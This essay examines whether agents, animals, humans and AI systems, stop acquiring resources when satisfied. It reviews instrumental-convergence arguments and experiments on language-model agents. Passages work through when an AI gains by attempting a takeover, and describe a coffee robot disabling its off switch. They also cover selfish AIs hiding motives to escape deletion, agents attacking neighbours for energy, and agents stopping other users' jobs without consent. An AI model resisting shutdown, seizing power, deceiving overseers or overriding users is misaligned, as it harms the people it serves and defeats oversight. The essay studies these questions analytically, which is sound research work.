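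Short working hours may reflect the low value of extra goods. People who move camp every few weeks have to carry what they own, so a second cooking pot is a burden. Where custom requires successful hunters to share, extra meat mostly feeds other families. Heavier hunting would also deplete the game around a camp sooner. Under any of these conditions, even someone who wanted a lot might stop working early.

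The anthropologist David Kaplan objected in 2000 that Sahlins had made hardship look like contentment. The !Kung lost weight in lean seasons, and about a fifth of their infants died in their first year. Women had nearly five children on average, so even if the !Kung wanted few possessions, that didn't keep their population small.

Richard Salisbury's study of the Siane, gardeners in the highlands of New Guinea, comes closer to a test, because their tools improved when steel axes replaced stone ones in the 1930s and 1940s. Salisbury estimated that men spent about 80 percent of their working time on subsistence with stone tools and about 50 percent with steel. They used the time they saved for ceremonies, politics and fighting rather than to grow much more food.

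The Siane men apparently had enough food, but they still wanted standing. Unlike hunger, the desire to rank above one's neighbours cannot be satisfied for everyone at once. If two men each want to give a feast 10 percent larger than the other's last one, the twentieth feast after the first will be almost seven times as large as the first.

### When numbers level off and use does not

Falling birth rates limit the number of people but not how much each person uses. If the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year while each person uses 1 percent more, total use still grows by about 0.5 percent a year and doubles in about 140 years. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* similarly criticizes simple population models for leaving out the rising consumption that people need to maintain their well-being.

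Energy use per person has plenty of room to rise. Americans each use about 270 gigajoules a year. If everyone used that much when the population reached its projected peak of 10.3 billion, the world would need almost five times as much energy as it does now. A lower peak would reduce the total. *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, treats falling fertility as a risk to demand forecasts.

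Whether people will want that much depends on the good. Human appetite for food is bounded, much as a cat's is. Even the richest countries supply no more than about 4,000 kilocalories per person a day, including what people throw away. But people can change what they eat without eating more calories. Cattle turn only about 3 percent of the energy in their feed into beef, so replacing 100 kilocalories of grain with beef takes some 3,300 kilocalories of feed. Part of that feed is grass that people could not eat, but cattle herds can still grow even when people eat no more calories than before.

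Artificial light is a very different case. Fouquet and Pearson (2006) estimated that by 2000 light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth of its 1800 price, and that each person used about 6,500 times as much. Incomes had also risen about 15-fold, so the lower price was not the only cause of the increase. Still, over that range the British behaved much more like Agent C than like Agent A.

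Energy use has fallen in some rich countries. Americans use about a fifth less energy per person than in the late 1970s. Part of the fall comes from moving factories abroad, and part from better engines, lamps and insulation, which provide the same heat, light and travel with less fuel. The fall is therefore only weak evidence that Americans have had enough of what energy provides, but it does show that total resource use can stop growing without anyone wanting less.

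### Why the human case is hard to read

Humans, unlike reindeer, increase much of their resource use through organisations, which makes the motives of individuals harder to infer. A firm may promote managers who make it grow and replace those who don't, so its directors can open another mine even if they are content with what they personally have. Growth in a modern economy therefore does not show that the people in it have unlimited wants.

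Competition between groups has a similar effect. A state that would otherwise keep a small army may build a large one because its neighbour has one, and that takes mines, factories and taxes. Societies that choose to stay small and poor also risk conquest by larger, richer ones. Part of human expansion may therefore come from fear or from the disappearance of restrained societies, even if most people would have settled for less.

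Culture also changes what people want. Nobody in 1800 wanted air travel. An inherited wish for comfort or status may have stayed the same while the ways to satisfy it multiplied, or people may have learned new wants from advertisers and neighbours. These possibilities are hard to tell apart.

Finally, humans are the only technological species. Comparing countries adds less evidence than their number suggests, because they trade, copy one another's schools and laws, and watch the same television programmes. When birth rates fall in a hundred countries within a century, some countries are probably following others, so the declines provide far fewer than a hundred separate tests of what people do when they can have more.

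## What each answer predicts for more capable artificial agents

If animals stop expanding because getting more is too hard for them, artificial agents should acquire more as they become more capable, even if their wants stay the same. If animals stop because they have had enough, how much an agent acquires should depend on what it wants, and a very capable AI might take very little.

The animal evidence doesn't carry over directly to AI. Animals' appetites have limits largely because getting or storing too much food endangered their ancestors. An AI has no such ancestors, and its motives come from how its developers train it, so it might be easier to satisfy than any animal or much harder. Researchers can still apply the same test to an AI by making resources easier to get and seeing whether it takes more.

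### The orangutan argument

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence, like horns, helps an animal get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although the males of both species sometimes fight over mates. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

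*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed, in which Stuart Russell used a coffee-fetching robot, an example from an earlier interview, to show that a machine can turn against people without a survival instinct. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, there is a 1 percent chance that a human will switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the human. If pressing the button carries no penalty, doing so raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so the robot presses it.

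Zador replied that pressing the button would be risky, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. If retaliation has a 2 percent chance of stopping the robot, pressing gives it only 0.98, so the robot doesn't press the button. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself harmlessly, for instance with a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

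The threat of retaliation limits the robot's capability, so it protects people only while the robot is bad at avoiding retaliation. LeCun's replies were mostly about motive. He argued that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. These protections could work at any level of capability, provided the designers get them right. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who summed up the discussion, thought the disagreement was about whether designers can get them right.

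LeCun cited the orangutan as evidence that instrumental goals are weak drives. But an orangutan has little to gain from dominance. It lives mostly alone, so it would have to seek out its neighbours and risk injury fighting them, and it could not make the losers do much for it. It may also be unable to foresee the benefits, since the evidence of planning in apes extends only about a day ahead. Orangutans do fight when there is something to gain, as when males compete for females.

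An instrumental goal can be only as strong as its contribution to the goal it serves. Suppose an orangutan finds enough fruit on 95 days out of 100, and dominating its neighbours would raise that to 96. Even a small risk of injury would outweigh the extra day of food. The same animal might behave very differently if dominance were safe and doubled its food supply. LeCun's example therefore doesn't show whether an orangutan is unwilling to dominate others or unable to gain enough from it to justify the risk.

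Alexander Turner, who was trying to prove theorems about instrumental convergence at the time, later criticised the debate as confused. Turner thought the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best policy, or that training will make the agent seek power, given what we know about its environment and possible goals. Turner accepted orangutans as some evidence that an intelligent mind can lack a drive for power. But orangutans might behave differently if they were more capable, and engineers might not know how to build a mind like theirs.

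Turner also suggested a better version of the argument. Some animals seek power and others seem not to, and developers will be trying to build AIs that don't, so why should we expect those AIs to resemble humans more than orangutans? The answer depends on how well developers can control what an AI wants.

### Usefulness without evolution

Another objection to the fear of power-seeking AI is that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AIs do not share. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith replies that the concern rests on power's usefulness. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, quotes his remark that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". Evolution may have made some people enjoy power for its own sake, but an agent that plans well could seek it without enjoying it.

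Carlsmith's explanation of why most people seem unambitious is close to the bounded-capability hypothesis. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and success is unlikely. But most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Carlsmith accepts that developers might be able to train AIs not to consider plans for seizing power, a trait that evolution did not select for in humans.

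The cheque is an unusually harmless example, because nobody loses anything when someone picks it up. Many people who would pick it up would not take the same amount of money from its owner, however easy that was.

### From useful means to catastrophic pursuit

Bostrom argues that many agents are likely to pursue not only survival and resources but also stable goals, greater intelligence and better technology, as means to their final goals. He combines this thesis, instrumental convergence, with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. If both theses are true, we may be able to predict what means a superintelligent AI will use without knowing its final goal.

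Thorstad argues that the fear of catastrophe requires the stronger claim that agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want some money and influence, but almost nobody tries to rule the world, partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. An AI might go that far if it cared much too little about what happened to people. It might also do so if it cared about people but could achieve so much of some other goal that the gain outweighed the harm to them, which Thorstad calls *rapid swamping*.

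Training sometimes produces the wrong goals. Thorstad describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a game. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks that language models are less prone to such mistakes because they learn from a vast range of text. When asked about curing cancer as quickly as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise an obvious moral objection, but its answer about an imaginary situation is weak evidence of how an agent would act if it had something to gain.

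Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence in 2021. They proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach, the agent does better by keeping more states within reach. Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room and settle in one of two states there. If it ranks these three outcomes at random, it will rank shutdown first only a third of the time.

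Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting sheep. If there are ten of them, one of them ranks highest in ten out of twelve cases, so by the same reasoning most agents will choose Dreamland. But a sensible agent would probably value all ten about equally, so we can infer little about its choice from the number of states. Thorstad concludes that we need to know which goals training is likely to produce, which the theorem does not address.

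### What random desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and works out what it would probably do. If the agent has only two options, such as gathering resources or leaving them, it is equally likely to prefer either. But when it has more options, or makes several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases in what it is likely to choose.

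The agent tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or accept new desires that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so if its preferences among the three are random, there is a two-thirds chance that it prefers one of those two most.

It also tends to keep its options open. If it can take one prize today or wait for nine others on later days, today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so it waits the other nine times.

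Finally, it tends to prefer acts with predictable results. An act with one certain outcome may be very good or very bad, so it is more often the best option than an act whose value is an average over many possible outcomes. In one of Gallow's examples, this bias gives three acts a 38, 33 and 29 percent chance of being preferred, instead of a third each.

None of these biases amounts to a desire for survival or resources. An agent might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if it survives, leads to the same choice again. Other things being equal, it will tend to play, because playing leaves more choices for later. A bias toward an act also doesn't make that act likely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

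Gallow also questions whether the drawbacks of acquiring resources shrink as intelligence rises. A drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't identify the drawbacks for an agent without knowing its desires. An agent that wants only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would not stop to gather resources, because that would cause delay. This objection is partly right. Greater capability reduces the effort, time and risk of acquiring something, and almost any agent that dislikes delay will mind gathering resources less if it takes a second instead of a year. But greater capability need not weaken an agent's other objections, and an agent that objects to theft may object just as strongly when theft is easy.

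### When power becomes attractive

Tarsney finds more truth in Bostrom's thesis than Gallow does. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra lotteries widen the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, almost every such agent will choose that situation and accept at least a small risk to get it.

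Real choices usually involve trade-offs between kinds of power, and which kind is more attractive can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the other nine at 1/12 each.

An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1, instead of boosting a good one, which gives it 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It prefers to boost the good outcome, which gives it 1/4, because ruling out a bad one gives it only 1/9. Tarsney proves that, because agents can differ in this way, no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the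 choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty does at least as well as it could in any other situation, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore concludes that Bostrom's thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts much less about agents with many strong rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may rule out things they want, such as a quiet life.

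Greater capability makes an agent's takeover attempt more likely to succeed, while contentment raises the chance of success the agent needs before it gains by trying. Suppose an agent has no objection to seizing power and values its best outcome at 1 and failure at 0. If it expects 0.3 from carrying on as it is, it gains by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success is above 30 percent. If it already expects 0.99, it needs a chance above 99 percent.

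An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But if people and an AI want different things and neither will give way, the AI can gain power only by reducing theirs.

### Whether one insatiable preference is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that an AI's contentment would protect people. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an agent with even one insatiable preference is insatiable overall. A diver who runs out of oxygen wants it urgently but does not stockpile it without end. If the diver also wants to make the world better and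 never considers it good enough, they will always have a use for more resources.

The argument is sound if nothing else the agent wants opposes taking more. In the opening model, Agent C's benefit from R units was 3√R, which rises without limit. Suppose an otherwise satisfied agent has the same preference at a hundredth of the strength. At a capability of 1, it takes almost nothing extra, but at a capability of 100 it takes as much as Agent C did at 1. A weak insatiable preference could therefore go unnoticed in early tests and become important later.

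Competing motives can change the result. Suppose Agent C also dislikes taking things from people, and this dislike counts as 0.1 against each unit it takes. The total weight against taking each unit is then 1/g + 0.1, where g is Agent C's capability.

| Capability (g) | Agent C takes | With the preference at a hundredth of the strength | With an objection of 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.0002 | 1.9 |
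| 100 | 22,500 | 2.25 | 186 |
| 10,000 | 225,000,000 | 22,500 | 225 |

With the objection, the agent never takes more than 225 units, however capable it becomes. Its desire is still insatiable, but past that point the objection to taking another unit outweighs the unit's value.

An objection that does not grow with the amount taken gives much weaker protection. Suppose Agent C's objection to breaking a rule has a weight of 50, however much it then takes. Before counting this objection, its net gain from taking its preferred amount is 2.25g, so it breaks the rule once g is above about 22. This is a simple case of the rapid swamping that Thorstad describes. A fixed objection can therefore fully restrain an agent at one level of capability and fail at a higher one.

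Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees, but they are endangered because people also want land and wood. In the model's terms, people's objection to destroying another hectare of forest is often too weak to stop them. A satiable AI might also have an enormous appetite. If it needed the resources of only one solar system, its motive would be bounded, but it could still destroy the Earth to get them.

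### How much certainty an agent would buy

If Anyone Builds It also makes a similar argument to Bostrom's about the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. An AI that can never be certain it has painted a car red might keep checking, and then build defences to stop anyone repainting it.

How far this goes depends on how quickly resources reduce the doubt. Suppose that success is worth 1, that the chance of failure is 2^(−R) after the agent has used R units, and that each unit costs 0.01/g. Every unit halves the remaining doubt. The agent stops when the benefit of a little more certainty equals its cost:

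0.693 × 2^(−R) = 0.01/g

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At g = 1 it takes about 6 units, which leaves a 1.4 percent chance of failure. At g = 1,000 it takes about 16. Each doubling of capability adds just one unit, so the agent would need a capability above 10^299 to take a thousand. Only if resources were completely free would it have no reason to stop.

Doubt might shrink more slowly as the agent uses more resources. If the chance of failure is 1/(1 + R), the agent stops at R = 10√g − 1, so its use of resources grows much faster as g increases.

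| Capability (g) | Units taken if each one halves the doubt | Units taken if failure is 1/(1 + R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 16.1 | 315 |
| 1,000,000 | 26.0 | 9,999 |

Repeated independent checks of a car's colour would roughly follow the middle column. Defence against unknown enemies might be closer to the last column, because each extra defence guards against only some of the remaining threats. The agent may also have doubts that no amount of resources can reduce, such as the suspicion that all its sensors share the same fault, and these give it no reason to take more.

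Taking more can also make failure more likely. With 6 units, the agent that halves its doubt has a 98.6 percent chance of success, so a plan that removed the remaining 1.4 percent of doubt would not be worthwhile if it carried a 2 percent risk of provoking people to shut the agent down. Small birds face a similar trade-off in how much fat they carry in winter. The certainty argument therefore shows that uncertain agents may keep finding uses for resources, but they will use vast amounts only if resources are easy to get, doubt shrinks slowly and nobody is likely to stop them.

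### Lazy agents and satisfied agents

Developers might try to avoid the problem by building an AI that does not like to work hard. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* (If Anyone Builds It) gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. A more capable agent gets more done with the same effort, and a lazy one may find it easiest to build a hard-working AI to do its work. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same source, adds that a lazy AI might remove its own laziness if that took little effort.

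This is a strong objection to relying on laziness, because a lazy agent may want a great deal and stop only because effort is unpleasant. An eager servant removes that limit. An agent like Agent A, which places no value on anything beyond 2.3 units, has no use for the servant's extra output. It could still cause harm by carelessly building a servant with unlimited wants, so it would also have to care about what its servants do.

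Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that training would produce only superficial laziness, which would disappear as an AI became more intelligent. They think a mind that pursues its goals without limiting its effort is simpler and more stable than one that pursues them just hard enough. Animals are a partial counterexample, since hunger reliably switches off in many species. But no animal can redesign its own brain, so we can't tell from them what would happen to an AI that could.

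### Paying an AI to be content

*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers find out which of an AI's unintended wants take few resources to satisfy. Developers would then satisfy those wants unless they catch the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI might want a high score for each task, and giving it one takes almost no resources.

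The proposal relies on an analogy with hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, although hunger is compatible with being a good person. A hungry dog may obey its trainer eagerly, but only while obedience is the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, the dog will probably be less helpful than a fed one. Developers who ask an AI to do research they can't check are like the trainer who can't see the dog.

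To decide how much to reward an AI, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble. The gamble might give a 99 percent chance of what the AI most wants among the things developers can easily provide, and otherwise a neutral outcome. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was roughly indifferent between the two. An AI whose wants were all easy to satisfy would then have little reason to rebel unless it thought its chance of success was above 99 percent. If it thought there was only a 90 percent chance that the developers would keep providing the reward, rebellion would become attractive at about an 89 percent chance of success.

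Redwood acknowledges that satisfying an AI's unintended wants has serious limits. An AI may hide what it wants, doubt the developers' promises or overestimate its chance of success. Satisfied AIs might also put less effort into their work, although developers could test for that. And if nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is an easily satisfied wish for high scores and the rest is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores still leaves the AI motivated to seek power. In the same way, mink with all the food they wanted still worked hard to reach water.

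Redwood does not expect the method to work indefinitely, because AIs far more powerful than humanity would probably still take control. That agrees with the takeover calculation above, in which a contented agent waits for better odds. Satisfying an AI's wants that take few resources to meet could still be useful while those odds remain low, especially if the AI helps make its successors safer.

### When satisfied agents multiply

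Even fully satisfied AIs could expand as a population, like Darwin's elephants. If each one uses a kilowatt and their number doubles every month, one AI becomes about a billion in thirty months, and their total power use rises from a kilowatt to about a terawatt. An AI might copy itself because two agents can finish a task sooner than one. A company might also run more copies because customers pay for their work, even if the AIs have no desire to multiply.

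If copies of an agent differ, selection may change what they want. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies evolutionary theory to competing AIs in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?*, natural selection requires individuals that vary, variation that affects how many successors they leave, and successors that resemble them. Hendrycks thinks AIs in a competitive economy will meet these conditions and therefore evolve to be selfish and seek dominance.

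"Selfish" can describe a trait's effects instead of a motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build a more intelligent successor that people understand less well, even if the AI only meant to help.

Boudry and Friederich reply that AIs are so far more like domestic animals than wild ones, because people decide which AIs to copy and which to abandon. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. GPT-5 did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild. AI developers can also borrow ideas from one another and redesign a system completely, whereas natural selection mostly works through small inherited changes.

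Domestication does not guarantee safety, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army might select the most lethal AIs. Breeders also get traits they didn't intend, such as the huge appetite of meat chickens. AI companies have commercial reasons to select agents that persist until they finish a task, and a stronger drive to acquire resources might come with that persistence.

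Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. The AIs quickest to occupy new computers would then be the first to multiply there, much as the fastest cane toads gathered and bred at the invasion front. Highly intelligent AIs might instead plan their own evolution. Selection would then no longer be blind and would not necessarily favour selfishness.

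The difference between domestic and feral AIs depends partly on how quickly people remove those with traits that lead to more copies. Suppose one AI in a thousand has a trait that leads to 10 percent more copies each week. If people don't interfere, AIs with the trait will outnumber the others after about 73 weeks. If people find and delete a tenth of the AIs with the trait every week, it slowly dies out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. If they delete only a twentieth, it still spreads, because 1.1 × 0.95 is 1.045.

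Selfish AIs might try to avoid deletion by hiding their motives. Boudry and Friederich object that such AIs would have to be selfish already, so deception cannot explain how selfishness first arose. But AIs could become harder to detect without intending to deceive anyone. If some selfish AIs are less conspicuous than others, more of them will survive each round of deletion and be copied. Australia's rabbits evolved resistance to a deadly virus in the same way, without intending to.

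## What current AI agents do when they have enough

To test whether an AI agent stops when it has enough, researchers can give it a target that it can overshoot. Animals have such a target for body temperature, since they can die of heat as well as cold. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models such goals and recorded how the models behaved over long runs.

### Keeping a level near 100

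Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, both much weaker than the best models of 2026, in ten runs of 100 steps each. At every step, the model read a level inside an imaginary body and answered with the number of potatoes it would eat. Each potato raised the level by one, and a small random change moved it up or down. The target level was 100, and potatoes were free and unlimited. After each step, the model read a reward, which fell if the level was too far above or below the target.

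When both models had one level to control, they kept it close to the target and rarely failed. Like the house cats, they had far more free food than they needed and left nearly all of it.

The models did much worse with two levels, A and B, although neither level affected the other and both resources were unlimited. Both models sometimes consumed one resource far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both levels well for 41 steps, then kept adding to B even though B was already too high. By step 100, B was 227 above its target. In another run, it started doing this at step 8, and B finished almost 11,000 above its target. In a third, the model waited while B fell from 48 to 31 above its target, but from step 67 it added about five units at nearly every step.

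Other runs stayed on target to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their records but no overall failure rate. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the drift because it began at a different step in each run. A count of failed runs would have avoided this problem. They add that a model that has begun to drift usually does not recover.

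### Wanting more or repeating a pattern

In the worst runs, GPT-4o mini's requests for B look more like counting than insatiable wanting. In the run that ended almost 11,000 above target, the requests rose in fives, with some interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. An agent that wanted as much as possible could have asked for a million at once. The model was not pursuing its reward either, because the reward fell as B rose. In the run that ended 227 above target, its last requests included 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, in that order.

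Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this *self-imitation*. A language model answers by continuing the text so far, and late in a run much of that text is its own earlier answers. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximising when a task becomes confusing, or that training may teach them to treat more of one good thing as making up for less of another. They do not decide between these explanations.

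*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models keep a goal active by frequently re-reading the task text, instead of forming the goal once and carrying it forward. By contrast, a mouse's hunger persists in its hormones and nerves. If a model has to rebuild its goal from the text at every step, its growing list of answers might compete with the original instruction and make self-imitation more likely, though this link to the runaway runs is a guess.

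Results from two other BioBlue tasks also count against a general drive to take more. In one task, the models harvested from a stock that regrew. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the stock to regrow well, but GPT-4o mini took too little, and in one run it was still taking only two to four units a step when the stock was full. In the other task, the models divided up to ten units a step between two goals, A and B, and each further unit for a goal brought less reward. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put every unit towards A from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. An even split would have produced the same total, so the model was balancing the goals poorly, not taking more. Telling the models that balance brings more reward reduced such failures but did not end them.

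The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have contributed, because it could suggest that more is better. Long runs also produce errors unrelated to greed. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

### Building the target into the reward

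The models in BioBlue read about their rewards but did not train on them. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. The designer normally decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derive it from the agent's needs. Let H be the current level of something the agent needs, H* the best level, or *set point*, and K the amount that an action adds. In the simplest case, the agent's drive is its distance from the set point:

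D(H) = |H* − H|

Its reward is the reduction in that distance:

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the set point is 100, the agent is at 90 and each meal adds 8. The first meal takes it to 98 and cuts the distance from 10 to 2, so the reward is 8. A second meal takes it to 106 and raises the distance from 2 to 6, so the reward is −4. An agent that has learned this eats one meal and stops, even if meals are free, and in that respect it resembles Agent A.

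For several needs at once, Keramati and Gutkin use

D = (Σ|h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where hᵢ is the level of need i, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n is larger than m, which is larger than 1. With a single need, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortage. Two units of food are then worth 100 − 64 = 36 to an agent that is 10 units short, but only 4 to an agent that is 2 units short. The same food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent, as it is to an animal.

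The agent must also give less weight to later rewards. Suppose it goes from 90 to 100, overshoots to 300 and then returns to 100. Its rewards are 10, −200 and 200, which add up to 10, the same as if it had stopped at 100. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a tenth, the total becomes 10 − 180 + 162 = −8, so overshooting earns less than stopping at 100. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the agent closest to its set points over time.

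*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reports that engineers have used this method to train simulated agents and real robots. The method does not guarantee modest use of resources. The agents learn to act before a need arises, as when a simulated animal starts to shiver at a bell that predicts cold. An agent that can predict a shortage could learn to build up a store, and the set point limits how much it consumes but not how much it stores. An agent may also misjudge the effect of what it consumes. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, animals estimate a food's effect partly from its taste, so very tasty food can lead them to overeat.

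The target also has to be achievable. Herbert Simon used the term *satisficing* for looking for a good enough result instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that a satisficing agent never settles on one option if its standard is too high. Its motive is bounded in principle, but it keeps searching much as an agent with an unbounded motive would.

Language models also sometimes continue after reaching a good enough result. *SimulCost* (2026) tested how well models chose settings for physics simulations. Experts who read the logs found cases where a model had an acceptable answer early but kept looking for the best one, although the instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. They also found the opposite error, where a model accepted the first answer that worked and missed more efficient ones.

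### A world with food and no goal

In all these tests, the designers defined what was enough. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave their agents no goal. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid where food appeared. An agent gained 50 units of energy by eating and used 2 to move, 1 to stay put and 150 to produce an offspring. It died if it ran out of energy. Agents could share energy with their neighbours or kill them for it.

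In one experiment, which allowed at most 60 agents on the grid, GPT-4.1-mini agents gathered plenty of energy and then mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Masumori and Ikegami call the first pattern satisficing. But the GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed in place only after the population had reached its limit, when they could no longer use energy to produce offspring. They may have stopped moving because they had no further use for energy.

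With no limit on numbers, a population of GPT-4o mini agents grew exponentially for all 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami did not repeat the experiment with other models because so many agents cost too much to run. The instructions listed reproduction as an option but did not tell the agents to do it. Most reproduced soon after they had the 150 units of energy they needed. As with Darwin's elephants, the population's total energy use could grow without any agent hoarding energy.

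Masumori and Ikegami also put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent.

They take this drop as a sign that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop fits imitation at least as well, since a model that continues whatever story the instructions begin would also behave differently in a game. The reported rates are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. With six trials each, a difference as large as five attacks versus one, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

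Masumori and Ikegami trace the agents' behaviour to human writing, which is full of people looking for food and avoiding death. The behaviour can still be harmful, because an agent that imitates a hungry person may still take the food. But this origin makes the agents' explanations poor evidence of what they want. One agent with 343 units of energy wrote that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation" but stayed where it was, with ten sources of food in view.

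### When groups leave resources unused

Agents that work for different people often have to share. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, using five models and 77 scenarios. The teams did worse in all four settings tested: a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code before a software release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings.

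The computing budget was too small for all the users' jobs. When one agent running on Claude Opus 5 served everyone, it achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. When each user had their own agent and the agents could message one another, they achieved 30 percent. Greed does not easily explain the lower score, because many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Teams also spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished. Adding an agent to direct the others raised the Claude teams' scores at every size, so the problem seems to have been a lack of priorities more than a lack of restraint.

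Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, compared with 0.6 times for Sonnet 5 and zero for Opus 5. This interference is ambiguous evidence of greed, because the group usually scored higher in runs where it happened.

In the clinic, agents were sometimes too reluctant to take a resource. Every appointment was full, so an urgent patient could get one only if an agent moved a routine patient. Opus 5's agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead. Clearer instructions, including a rule against such alternatives, raised the teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, so the agents' apparent restraint depended heavily on their instructions.

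Agents may also leave a resource alone because they don't know it is available. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents had one job each and shared two simulated servers, A and B. Server A had failed and recovered, but a delayed report still listed it as unavailable. In one test, B had already turned the remaining agents away, yet none tried A unless their instructions explained that it might recover. With that explanation and a more detailed report, 99 percent of the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A.

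In a later test, good information led agents to make the same choice and leave capacity unused. Nine jobs remained, and A could finish six of them and B two. All nine Haiku agents were told that A was working, and all nine chose it, so they finished six jobs instead of eight and left B idle. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after such news. Giving each agent a different number, with no instruction about how to use it, spread the requests better in two models.

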